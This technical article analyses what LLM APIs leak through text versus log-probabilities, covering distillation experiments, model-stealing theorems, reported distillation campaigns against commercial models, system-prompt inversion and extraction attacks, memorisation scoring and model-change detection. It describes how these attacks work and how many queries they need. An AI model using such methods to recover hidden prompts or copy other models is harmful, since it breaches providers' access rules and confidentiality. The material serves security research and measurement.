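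Anshumann and colleagues prove that, at a single position, no choice of k tokens comes closer to the full distribution than the top k, when the probabilities kept are rescaled to add up to 1. A sampled token approximates the distribution at any one position much less accurately, but its errors average out over a training run, while those from keeping the top k don't.

One fix is to add a "ghost token" that holds the total probability of all tokens outside the top k. The student then learns that total, but not how to divide it among those tokens. With k = 1, the student in the example would aim for 0.7 on "table" and split the remaining 0.3 in its own current proportions, giving 0.18 to "shelf" and 0.12 to "floor" instead of 0.2 and 0.1.

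A caller who receives both the top k and the sampled token can remove the bias. The target uses the exact probabilities for the top k and adds a 1 for the sampled token only if that token is outside the top k. With k = 2, this gives (0.7, 0.2, 0) in 90% of draws and (0.7, 0.2, 1) in the other 10%, which averages to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The only remaining randomness comes from the rare tokens.

### A test at equal token budgets

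Anshumann and colleagues compared these targets by training students with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, using a teacher with 3 billion parameters. At each position, the student's target was the token that actually came next, the teacher's full probabilities, the teacher's top k probabilities, or the frequencies of tokens drawn repeatedly from the teacher's distribution. The main version of the sampling method used 50 draws per position, which produced about 12 different tokens. The loss in the table is the average surprisal of the next token in nats, so lower is better.

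| Target at each position | Loss |
|---|---|
| Actual next token, no teacher | 2.81 |
| Top 3 probabilities | 3.04 |
| Top 12 | 2.87 |
| Top 25 | 2.82 |
| Top 50 | 2.80 |
| Top 100 | 2.77 |
| Top 300 | 2.76 |
| Sampled, 2.4 different tokens on average | 2.77 |
| Sampled, 5 different tokens | 2.75 |
| Sampled, 12 different tokens | 2.75 |
| Full probabilities | 2.75 |

Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for only its top 25 tokens or fewer did worse than students with no teacher. They were also overconfident. With the top 12 tokens, their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for students trained on 12 sampled tokens and 0.7 for those trained on the full probabilities.

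The gradients explain the difference. Over one training batch of about a million positions, the gradient from sampled targets was within 4° of the gradient from full probabilities. The gradient from only the top 12 probabilities was off by 58°, and the gradient from the top 300 was still off by 30°. If the 4° is all sampling noise, the gradient from a single draw per position, which is what ordinary text provides, would be about seven times as noisy and off by roughly 26°. Larger batches would reduce that angle, but the 30° error from the top 300 would remain because it is mostly bias.

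OpenAI's limit of 20 log-probabilities falls in the range where plain top-k training did harm, but the top 20 still helped when Anshumann and colleagues assigned the leftover probability to the token that came next. With this change, the top 20 closed 73% of the gap between training without a teacher and training on the teacher's full probabilities, and the top 100 closed 97%.

They also trained a student with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with the open model Llama 3 8B as its teacher. The benchmark scores are averages over several tests, measured before and after the student was trained to follow instructions.

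| Target at each position | Loss | Benchmark score | Score after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next token, no teacher | 2.37 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Sampled, 12 different tokens | 2.35 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Full probabilities | 2.34 | 57.5 | 58.4 |

The top-k students again had a worse loss than the student with no teacher but scored better on the benchmarks, so students can learn useful skills even from a biased target. When a larger model graded the students' written answers, the student that learned from samples averaged 65.6, and the one that learned from full probabilities averaged 62.2. Anshumann and colleagues suspect that some noise in the targets helps, but it is safer to conclude that sampling did no harm.

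The differences narrowed when the 300-million-parameter students trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. The loss was 2.48 whether a student had no teacher, samples from a teacher or a teacher's full probabilities. The two students with a teacher still scored 1.2 points higher on the benchmarks than the one without.

These results don't carry over directly to an API customer who buys text. Fifty draws at each of 10 billion positions would be 500 billion draws, each after a prefix the customer chose, whereas an ordinary reply gives one draw at each position of a text the teacher generated itself. The experiment shows that the exact probabilities aren't needed, but it doesn't measure what it would take to replace them with single draws, which the calculation above estimates only roughly.

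Even with full log-probabilities, someone distilling another company's model through an API normally can't first train that model on the kind of text used to teach the student. Anshumann and colleagues could do this with Llama 3 8B, and it improved their results. When they used the original model to teach a 300-million-parameter student on a new set of web pages, the loss fell only from 2.99 to 2.98. It reached 2.96 when they first trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of the same kind of text.

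Storage is another reason to discard most of the probabilities. Llama 3's full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes, while twelve sampled tokens per position, at three bytes each, would take 36 terabytes.

### When the two models use different tokens

The Samsung student models could use their teacher's probabilities directly because they shared its vocabulary. A competitor's model often has a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, in which case the teacher's probabilities refer to tokens that the student doesn't have.

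Suppose the teacher splits "bookshelf" into two tokens, "book" and "shelf", while the student has a single token for the whole word. After "He repaired the", the teacher gives "book" a probability of 0.3, which covers "book", "bookshelf", "bookcase" and every other word that starts with that token. To find the student's target probability for "bookshelf", the developer also needs the teacher's distribution after "He repaired the book". If "shelf" has a probability of 0.4 there, the target is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Doing this for every long token in the student's vocabulary would take many extra queries.

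If the student has the shorter tokens, the developer has to add up the probabilities of all the teacher's tokens that begin with "book". Full log-probabilities allow this, but the top 20 will usually miss some of those tokens.

Training on text avoids the problem, because the student's tokenizer can split the teacher's reply into its own tokens. A developer could also give the student the teacher's tokenizer, but changing the tokenizer of a trained model takes a lot of work. Researchers have proposed training losses that work across tokenizers, though a student that shares its teacher's vocabulary can use the teacher's probabilities directly, without conversion.

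### What theory guarantees

The gradient argument shows that training on sampled text has the right target, but it doesn't establish how many queries a caller needs to learn a model's whole distribution over texts. Two theorems give an answer for idealised models.

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) assume an API that returns only text. The caller submits any beginning of a text, and the API returns a random continuation up to a fixed total length T. They define the models they can learn using a table of probabilities for each possible length of the beginning. Each table has a column for every beginning of that length and a row for every possible continuation, and each entry is the probability of that continuation given that beginning. The model has rank S if, in every table, S columns are enough to build all the others as weighted sums.

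Their algorithm learns a close copy of any such model with a vocabulary of V tokens. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, V, T and 1/η, where η is both the chance of failure and the largest error the copy may make in the probability of any event. The copy can then generate any amount of text without further queries to the original model.

The algorithm looks for a small set of beginnings whose continuations can represent those of all other beginnings. To generate text, it keeps a weight for each beginning in the set and updates the weights after every token. Small errors would normally compound with each update and ruin a long text. Liu and Moitra prevent this by solving an optimisation problem after each token, which moves the estimate back towards a consistent distribution.

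Golowich and colleagues assume an API that returns more information: the log-probability of every token that could follow a given beginning. For their models, a similar table of logits has low rank. Each row is a beginning, and each column pairs a possible continuation with the token after it. The weights and errors therefore concern logits, and the models can be far richer than those with low rank in probabilities. Their algorithm also runs in polynomial time and copies the whole distribution.

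Sampled text alone would not be enough if the learner couldn't choose the prompts. Even a model with a logit rank of 2 can encode a problem called noisy parity. For example, such a model could write 100 random binary digits and then a final digit. The final digit shows, with a 10% error rate, whether a secret subset of the 100 contains an odd number of ones. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the subset from random examples.

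A caller who can choose the prompt can easily solve this problem from text. They submit 99 zeros and a single one, ask for the last digit a few dozen times, and take the majority answer. If the answer is usually 1, the position of the one belongs to the secret subset. Repeating this for each position takes a few thousand queries. This example is therefore not evidence that learning such models requires log-probabilities.

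Neither theorem describes a commercial model closely. Liu and Moitra chose their setting because it is mathematically tractable. It includes hidden Markov models, an older kind of language model that Golowich and colleagues consider too simple to produce meaningful text. The setting also requires an API that continues any opening text, including a half-written answer, which not every chat API accepts.

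Low logit rank is a more realistic assumption, but it holds only approximately. Golowich and colleagues measured it on OLMo2-1B, an open model, using 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The error of the best approximation fell roughly as 1/d^0.1, where d is the rank, so halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times as high. Their theorem requires the error to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C, and the measured model doesn't meet that condition. A simplified version of the algorithm still learned something from TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. One sentence the algorithm generated described "a big house, where a family lived in the house".

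### Distillation in practice

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling commercial models on a large scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through resellers that hide who the customer is. One tactic it describes is getting a model to write out its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to an answer.

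Some of the advisory's details can't be right as they stand. It dates DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and connects it to R1 and V3, but it lists as sources GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so anyone can run it and read all its log-probabilities without using an API.

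China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used around the world, including by American companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice, a US official told Reuters, whose investigation AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The official said the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

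The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. The same official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation isn't illegal, Reuters notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

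Anthropic's reports are the most useful for comparing text with log-probabilities, because its API doesn't return log-probabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

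Later figures were higher. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two counts may overlap. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account.

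Other companies have reported attacks too. Lawfare mentions one that sent 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. The providers made all of these counts themselves, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which gives it a reason to stress the scale of the problem. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the student model improved.

A distiller can work with a few thousand text answers. Reuters describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Because the answers were text, it didn't matter that o1 and Qwen have different tokenizers.

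### How much of the commercial risk comes from text

The campaigns against Claude show that withholding log-probabilities doesn't prevent large-scale distillation. They can't establish on their own that text carries most of the commercial risk, because anyone who distilled Claude had to use text. Better evidence would be how often distillers asked for log-probabilities from models that offered them.

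According to Anthropic, the distillers wanted Claude's coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training. Both the reasoning and the grades arrive as text. Log-probabilities would add how likely Claude was to phrase each step differently, which is much less useful to someone who wants a working solution.

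A developer distilling a model may want the student to answer correctly rather than to match the teacher's distribution. Jagielski and colleagues call these goals accuracy and fidelity. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem in 60% of attempts. A student that matched its probabilities perfectly would also fail 40% of the time, but the developer can check the teacher's answers and train only on the correct ones. Alibaba researchers did something similar in 2025, when they refined and scored responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4o before training smaller Qwen models on them, according to Reuters.

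Log-probabilities would matter more to a distiller who can send only a few queries. In the Samsung experiments, a teacher's probabilities lowered the small student's loss at 10 billion tokens but made no difference at 100 billion. Providers look for distillation partly by the volume of requests, so a distiller who learned more from each reply could send fewer requests and be harder to catch. Log-probabilities would help most if the student used the teacher's tokenizer.

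Reuters writes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The White House took the same view in an April 2026 memo, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), and described the danger as similar models at a lower price. Five thousand answers can contribute to such a model, and so can millions of exchanges with an API that returns no probabilities.

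Most of the commercial risk from distillation therefore probably comes from text, although the evidence for "most" is indirect. To test this directly, researchers could train the same student model twice on a commercial model's replies, once with the log-probabilities and once without, and compare how many queries each version needed to reach the same score.

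## Measured gaps for hidden prompts, memorised text and model changes

Researchers have directly compared what text and log-probabilities reveal about targets narrower than a model's whole behaviour. They have tried to recover hidden prompts, check whether a model has memorised a passage, and detect whether a provider has changed a model. Log-probabilities cut the cost about a thousandfold in some of these tests, while text did as well or better in others.

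### Recovering a hidden prompt

Companies often build a product by placing their own instructions, called a system prompt, before each customer's message. The customer can't see these instructions, but they affect every probability the model computes. Morris and colleagues tested how long such effects last by replacing one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities, stored at 16 bits each, with and without the swap. Up to 100 tokens later, the overall distribution had barely changed, but many of its bits still differed, mainly in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

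Some of those bits could be useless, because even a tiny numerical change alters the last digits of a number. A better test is whether anyone can recover the prompt from the probabilities. Morris and colleagues trained a 222-million-parameter model, which they call an inverter, to do this. They trained it on 2.3 million instructions, each paired with the 32,000 probabilities that Llama 2 7B computed for the first token of its reply. They trained another inverter on only the text of replies.

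They then tested both inverters on new instructions from the same collection, with Llama 2 Chat as the target. The inverter with full probabilities recovered 23% of the prompts exactly, and the text inverter recovered none. The gap was much smaller on token F1, a softer measure that combines the share of the prompt's tokens that appear in the guess with the share of the guess's tokens that appear in the prompt. The scores were 76 out of 100 with probabilities and 65 with text, so the text inverter still recovered most of a typical prompt's words.

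When Morris and colleagues removed all but the k most likely tokens, this inverter recovered prompts poorly until k covered nearly the whole vocabulary. But it was trained on full probability vectors, and an inverter trained on the top 20 might do better. The result therefore doesn't prove that 20 log-probabilities reveal little about a prompt.

They also simulated an API that returned only text, and rebuilt the probabilities from that text before running the inverter. Searching with a logit bias took fewer queries than counting samples to give useful results, because much of the useful information is in the rarest tokens.

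*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) changed the results for both log-probability and text replies. It introduces PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), which uses the probabilities at several consecutive positions instead of one. This would normally mean feeding the inverter hundreds of thousands of numbers. PILS needs far fewer because of the softmax bottleneck. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, about 4,200 log-probabilities per position contain all the information in the full vector.

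The table shows how often each method recovered the exact prompt from Llama 2 Chat. The text-only inverter is newer and stronger than the one Morris and colleagues built. Only the first set of prompts resembles the inverters' training data.

| What the inverter receives | New instructions | Code requests | Anthropic dialogue prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Log-probabilities at 1 position (Morris and colleagues' best) | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
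| Log-probabilities at 1 position (PILS) | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Log-probabilities at 32 positions (PILS) | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| Log-probabilities at 64 positions (PILS) | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The newer text inverter recovered prompts about as well as inversion from one position's log-probabilities on new instructions, and better on code requests. So the earlier text inverter made zero exact recoveries because the method was weak, not because the text lacked the information. This doesn't conflict with the rule that log-probabilities never leak less than the token sampled at the same position, because a text reply covers many positions and the log-probabilities here covered only one.

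With 32 positions, log-probabilities recovered about twice as many prompts as text did on new instructions, and 3.5 times as many on code requests. Part of this gain comes from the text itself, because the target model used greedy decoding, so the most likely token at each position is also the token it wrote, and models tend to echo their prompts. In one example, the inverter recovered "afraid" only after the model had produced "fear", but it also recovered "felt" after the model produced "have", a much less obvious clue.

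These figures measure accuracy without accounting for the number of queries. Thirty-two positions with 4,200 log-probabilities each come to about 134,000 numbers for one prompt. An API that returned full log-probabilities would supply them in a single call, but at four log-probabilities per query, the rate of the best attack in 2024, collecting them would take about 34,000 queries.

The advantage also shrank for system prompts, which are the main thing people would use an inverter to recover. On a collection of role-playing instructions, PILS had a token F1 of 38, against 25 for the text inverter. On instructions from OpenAI's GPT Store, it had 34 against 32, a difference within the margin of error. Neither method came close to recovering a typical system prompt word for word, probably because developers train chat models not to reveal such instructions.

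Inverters recovered prompts more accurately from text than from log-probabilities when they had not been trained on the target model. On new instructions to Mistral 7B Instruct, a text inverter had a token F1 of 61, compared with 38 for an inverter trained on log-probabilities from Llama 2 7B Chat. The text inverter also scored higher on code requests (70 to 43) and dialogue prompts (36 to 19). The paper suggests that the log-probability inverter learned details specific to Llama 2, whereas the text inverter had to learn clues that hold for many models.

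This result concerns what current inverters can use rather than what the replies contain, since an attacker who had both kinds of reply could still ignore the log-probabilities. But it matters for commercial models. Training PILS took replies to about 2 million prompts, and collecting log-probabilities for 16 positions in each reply would mean gathering 134 billion numbers. Few attackers could collect that many through a restricted API, so most would have to train on an open model and hope that the inverter transferred. Newer methods may use outputs differently. The current version of *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, describes one called Inv²A, which uses the language model as the decoder and trains only a small encoder to turn outputs into something the model can decode.

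### Counting queries instead of recovered prompts

Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many queries an attack needed with different kinds of reply. In one of their three tasks, the attacker tried to extract system prompts taken from a public collection, with 1,000 prompts in each test set. An attempt succeeded if the extracted text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches in the same order. They limited each attack to 2,000 queries.

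Across the three tasks, attacks reportedly took about 1,000 queries with the answer text alone and about 100 with log-probabilities as well. Revealing the model's full step-by-step reasoning brought the number down to a few dozen. The reasoning is text too, so the gap between text and log-probabilities depends partly on how much text the API shows. These round numbers cover all three tasks together, so the factor of ten may not be exact for system prompts. The true gap could be larger if some text-only attacks hit the 2,000-query limit.

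Log-probabilities helped only adaptive attacks, which use each reply to choose the next query. Attacks that sent paraphrased requests without adapting to the replies did not use the log-probabilities, so they needed the same number of queries with or without them.

Kaneko and Baldwin explain their results with the simpler of their two lower bounds, by which an attacker who learns I bits per reply and tolerates an error of ε needs at least

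log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. This bound fails for a noiseless answer to a yes-or-no question, which carries 1 bit and settles the matter in one query at any ε.

The bound can also fail for noisy text. In the earlier example, model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.5, so each sampled token carries 0.147 bits about which model is running. For an error rate of 1%, the formula requires 6.64 / 0.147, or about 45 samples. But an attacker who draws 25 samples and guesses A if at least 19 are "yes", and B otherwise, is wrong only 0.8% of the time.

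The mistake is in one step of the proof. It starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For N queries, this gives

N × I ≥ H(T) − (the uncertainty that an error rate of ε allows)

where H(T) is the attacker's initial uncertainty about the target T. Kaneko and Baldwin observe that the term in brackets is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε). That doesn't follow. Subtracting something smaller than log₂(1/ε) from H(T) shows only that N × I is greater than H(T) − log₂(1/ε). For a yes-or-no question and an error of 1%, this is 1 − 6.6, a negative number, so the inequality puts no limit on N.

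What Fano's inequality does support, for a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, is

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. With ε at 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.92. The bound is then one query for the noiseless reply, which is exactly right, and 7 samples for the two models, which is true but well below the number an attacker needs. However small ε becomes, the top never exceeds 1.

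For a target with many possible values, the earlier formula with K applies. The simpler formula is also true in that case, but for the hidden prompt of 50 random tokens it gives a requirement of only 3.3 bits instead of 746, so it is almost useless for judging how hard the prompt is to recover.

The log₂(1/ε) term is partly right. When replies are noisy and independent, each additional reply eventually cuts the error by about the same factor, so the number of queries grows in proportion to log(1/ε). But that factor depends on how easily the replies under one answer can be told apart from those under the other, and the value of I alone doesn't determine this.

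The measurements are more reliable than the formula. Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak on logarithmic scales and fitted a line for each of seven models. For adaptive attacks, the slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. The slope stayed close to −1 when they varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 and top_p from 0.5 to 0.95. For non-adaptive attacks, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

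Any formula in which the number of queries equals a constant divided by I gives a slope of −1, whatever the constant. The slope therefore supports the inverse relationship but can't confirm that the constant is log₂(1/ε). It also can't show how many queries it takes to recover a prompt of a given length, because the estimated leak was each reply's information about whether the attack had succeeded. That yes-or-no fact holds at most 1 bit, while the wording of a system prompt may hold hundreds.

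### Checking whether a model has memorised a passage

Log-probabilities have a much larger advantage over sampling when the caller already has the text and only wants to know how likely the model is to reproduce it. For example, a newspaper might check one of its articles, or a person might check a document that contains their phone number.

The probability that a model continues an opening with a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given all the tokens before it. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so one query that scores the whole passage is enough to calculate the probability, and the model doesn't have to generate anything.

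With text alone, the caller has to send the opening repeatedly and wait for the passage to appear. If its probability is q, then the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, use this to find how many samples the caller needs to see the passage at least once with probability p:

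n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For q = 0.001 and p = 0.9, this gives 2,302 samples, or about 115,000 tokens of output for a 50-token passage. Using log-probabilities takes one pass over the opening and the passage.

A caller who sees the passage once also doesn't learn its probability. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples, which corresponds to a relative sampling error of 10%.

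Hayes and colleagues checked that scoring and sampling agree. They generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages from the training data of Pythia 6.9B, an open model. The passages appeared about as often as their scores predicted.

They also compared scoring with the usual test for memorisation, which generates one greedy continuation and looks for an exact match. On 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the passages with Pythia 2.8B and 3.1% with Pythia 12B. By scoring, they found that repeated sampling could eventually produce 9.0% and 16.1%.

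Greedy decoding can miss memorised text. Pythia 12B had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens of one passage, so a caller would need about six samples on average to see it. But the correct token at one position was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different token there and the rest of its output did not return to the passage. Repeating the query at temperature 0 would never have revealed it.

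All this requires an API that scores text the caller supplies, but many APIs return log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates. With those APIs, a caller could still send the opening plus the passage so far, ask for one more token, and look for the correct one among the top 20. A 50-token passage would take 50 calls, far fewer than 2,302. If the passage has a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.87, so most of its tokens would be near the top. But the method requires an API that continues half-finished text, and one token outside the top 20 would leave the score incomplete.

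Scoring also can't reveal a passage the caller doesn't already have. Someone looking for unknown private data in a model has to generate text, although log-probabilities may then help identify the memorised parts.

A single score also doesn't cover near copies, which can matter as much for copyright or privacy. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with at most two tokens replaced, given a vocabulary of 32,000. Cooper and colleagues report that LLaMA 13B had a 14% chance of producing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and a 36% chance of producing either that passage or one of just two near copies.

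Their method avoids scoring every such near copy. It builds continuations one token at a time, keeps the 20 most probable at each step, and adds up the probabilities of those that end up close enough to the passage. This total is a lower bound on the chance of a near copy, and computing it takes roughly as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage with about a 1% chance of a near copy, the bound was 89% of the value estimated from 10,000 samples.

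In some tests, the exact passage had zero probability under the sampling settings, but near copies had a combined probability of over 0.85. A single sample would probably have revealed that the model had memorised the passage, but a score for the exact wording would not have.

### Detecting a change in the model

Customers may also want to know whether the model behind an API has changed. A provider can update it, compress it to save money or change the software it runs on without telling them. To detect a change, customers only need to learn a single yes-or-no fact, not the model's weights or even what changed.

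Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, test for model changes with the prompt "x". They request one token of output with its top log-probabilities, ten times on an earlier date and ten times on a later one. They compare each token's average log-probability on the two dates, then average the differences over all the tokens. To see whether the result is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the 20 replies between the dates many times and recalculate it each time.

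Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because the server processes each request alongside other customers' and may use different hardware. Repeating the request on each date averages out this noise.

To evaluate their test, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They fine-tuned some on small amounts of new data, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared their test with two others, one based on differences in the wording of replies and one based on accuracy on algebra questions. The AUC in the table is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

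| What the test compares | Input tokens | Output tokens | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token after "x" | 28 | 20 | 0.915 |
| Text of replies to 25 prompts, up to 50 tokens each | 29,000 | 20,000 | 0.670 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 210,000 | 9,900 | 0.878 |

The log-probability test was more accurate than the test based on wording, which used about 1,000 times as many tokens. The algebra test came much closer in accuracy, with overlapping margins of error, but used over 4,000 times as many tokens as the log-probability test.

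Log-probabilities also revealed smaller changes. The log-probability test reached an AUC of 0.9 when Chauvin and colleagues removed one weight in 1,024, the smallest share they tried. The algebra test reached that score only when they removed one in 16, and the wording test only when they removed half.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so these results don't show how often the test is right in practice.

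### Prompts where two tokens nearly tie

The wording test used ordinary prompts, which are poorly suited to detecting model changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows that a caller who sees only text can do far better with "border inputs", prompts after which two or more tokens are tied or almost tied as the most likely next token. At a temperature close to 0, even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and change the reply.

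The explanation uses Fisher information, which measures how much a random sample reveals about a small change in the quantity behind it. Suppose only two tokens matter, and d is the difference between their logits. At temperature T, the probability of the first token is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If a change to the model shifts d by a small amount δ, then p moves by about p(1 − p)δ/T. This is the signal. The noise comes from sampling, and for one draw its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the signal by the noise and squaring the result gives

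p(1 − p)δ² / T²

The coefficient of δ², p(1 − p)/T², is the Fisher information that one sampled token carries about d. The number of samples needed to detect a small change is inversely proportional to this coefficient.

Lowering the temperature T magnifies the signal, because the server divides the logits by T, but it also pushes p towards 0 or 1, where the reply hardly ever varies. Unless the two tokens are tied, the second effect is larger, because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially. If they are tied, p stays at 0.5, so lowering the temperature only magnifies the signal.

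| Temperature | Fisher information with a tie (d = 0) | With a gap of 1 (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

At temperature 1, the tie hardly matters. If the model changes enough to shift d by 0.1, a caller needs about 400 samples before the expected shift is as large as the sampling error, and more to be confident that the model changed. At temperature 0.01, the same change turns an even split into one token appearing more than 99.99% of the time, so a few samples are enough. If the logits were 1 apart instead of tied, the caller would see the same token before and after the change at this temperature.

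Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove the same result for a whole vocabulary. As the temperature approaches 0, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit if two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, and falls to zero if only one token has the highest logit. The only exceptions in the tied case are changes that shift all the tied logits equally, and almost no change does that.

A caller with log-probabilities can calculate d by subtracting one token's log-probability from another's, so a shift of 0.1 is equally visible whatever d was before, and no tie is needed. The border input lets a text-only caller see that small shift as a different word. Using such an input is an extreme case of the active-learning rule that the best questions are those on which the candidate models disagree.

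Servers round logits, which creates exact ties that should almost never happen if logits could take any value. Noise between identical requests can also change which token ranks first in a near-tie. The same prompt can therefore give different replies even at temperature 0. To find border inputs, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They tested 20,000 candidates on each of nine open models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model.

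The test for model changes collects 50 reference replies for each of five border inputs, then sends each input three more times. Three replies to one input are weak evidence, because an input with two equally likely tokens gives three identical replies a quarter of the time. The probability that all five inputs do so is about one in 1,000 if the model has not changed.

The border-input test detected altered versions of the nine models with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best other text-only test had an AUC of 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probabilities still worked somewhat better. On models fine-tuned for a single step, the border-input test had an AUC of 0.87.

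The text test's yearly price of $2.20 is 16 times the $0.14 given for the log-probability test in the 2025 paper because it covers more calls. The $2.20 covers all 15 calls of each check, while the $0.14 covers one call an hour, although a full log-probability comparison uses ten calls from each date. Fifteen log-probability calls an hour would cost about $2.10, so the two tests cost nearly the same per call but need different numbers of calls. The AUCs in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because the later paper used more models and included smaller changes.

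Border inputs have drawbacks that log-probabilities avoid. The caller has to search for them first, which took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints tested. They also don't carry over to other models. Being a border input for one model multiplied an input's odds of being one for a different model by only 1.07. Trying 1,000 prompts found at least one border input for 73% of 131 commercial endpoints, and further searching raised this to 78%. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the caller couldn't see the first token it produced.

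In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the test flagged eight lasting changes. Together AI's public records confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

For this target, choosing better prompts removed most of an apparent thousandfold gap between log-probabilities and sampled text. But callers can't always choose the prompt. Someone checking for a memorised passage has to use the words that lead into it, and if the passage has a probability of 0.001 after those words, the check will take thousands of text samples. The gap therefore depends on what the caller wants to know and whether they can find a prompt that makes the answer visible in the text.

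## How API restrictions change the leak, and what providers return in 2026

Providers have many options between returning a full vector of log-probabilities and returning only text. They can reduce the information in each reply by returning a short list of log-probabilities or making the values less precise. They can also restrict what a caller can do with many replies by limiting how often customers request log-probabilities or preventing customers from combining them with a logit bias.

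### How much a shortened list can hold

An API that returns the 20 most likely tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, with a 16-bit log-probability for each, can reveal at most 591 bits through that list. There are 100,000! / (20! × 99,980!) possible sets of 20 tokens, so identifying the set takes 271 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. The log-probabilities add at most 20 × 16 = 320 bits. The order of the list adds nothing, because the log-probabilities already determine it. If the server samples a token from outside the list, its identity can add up to 16.6 bits more.

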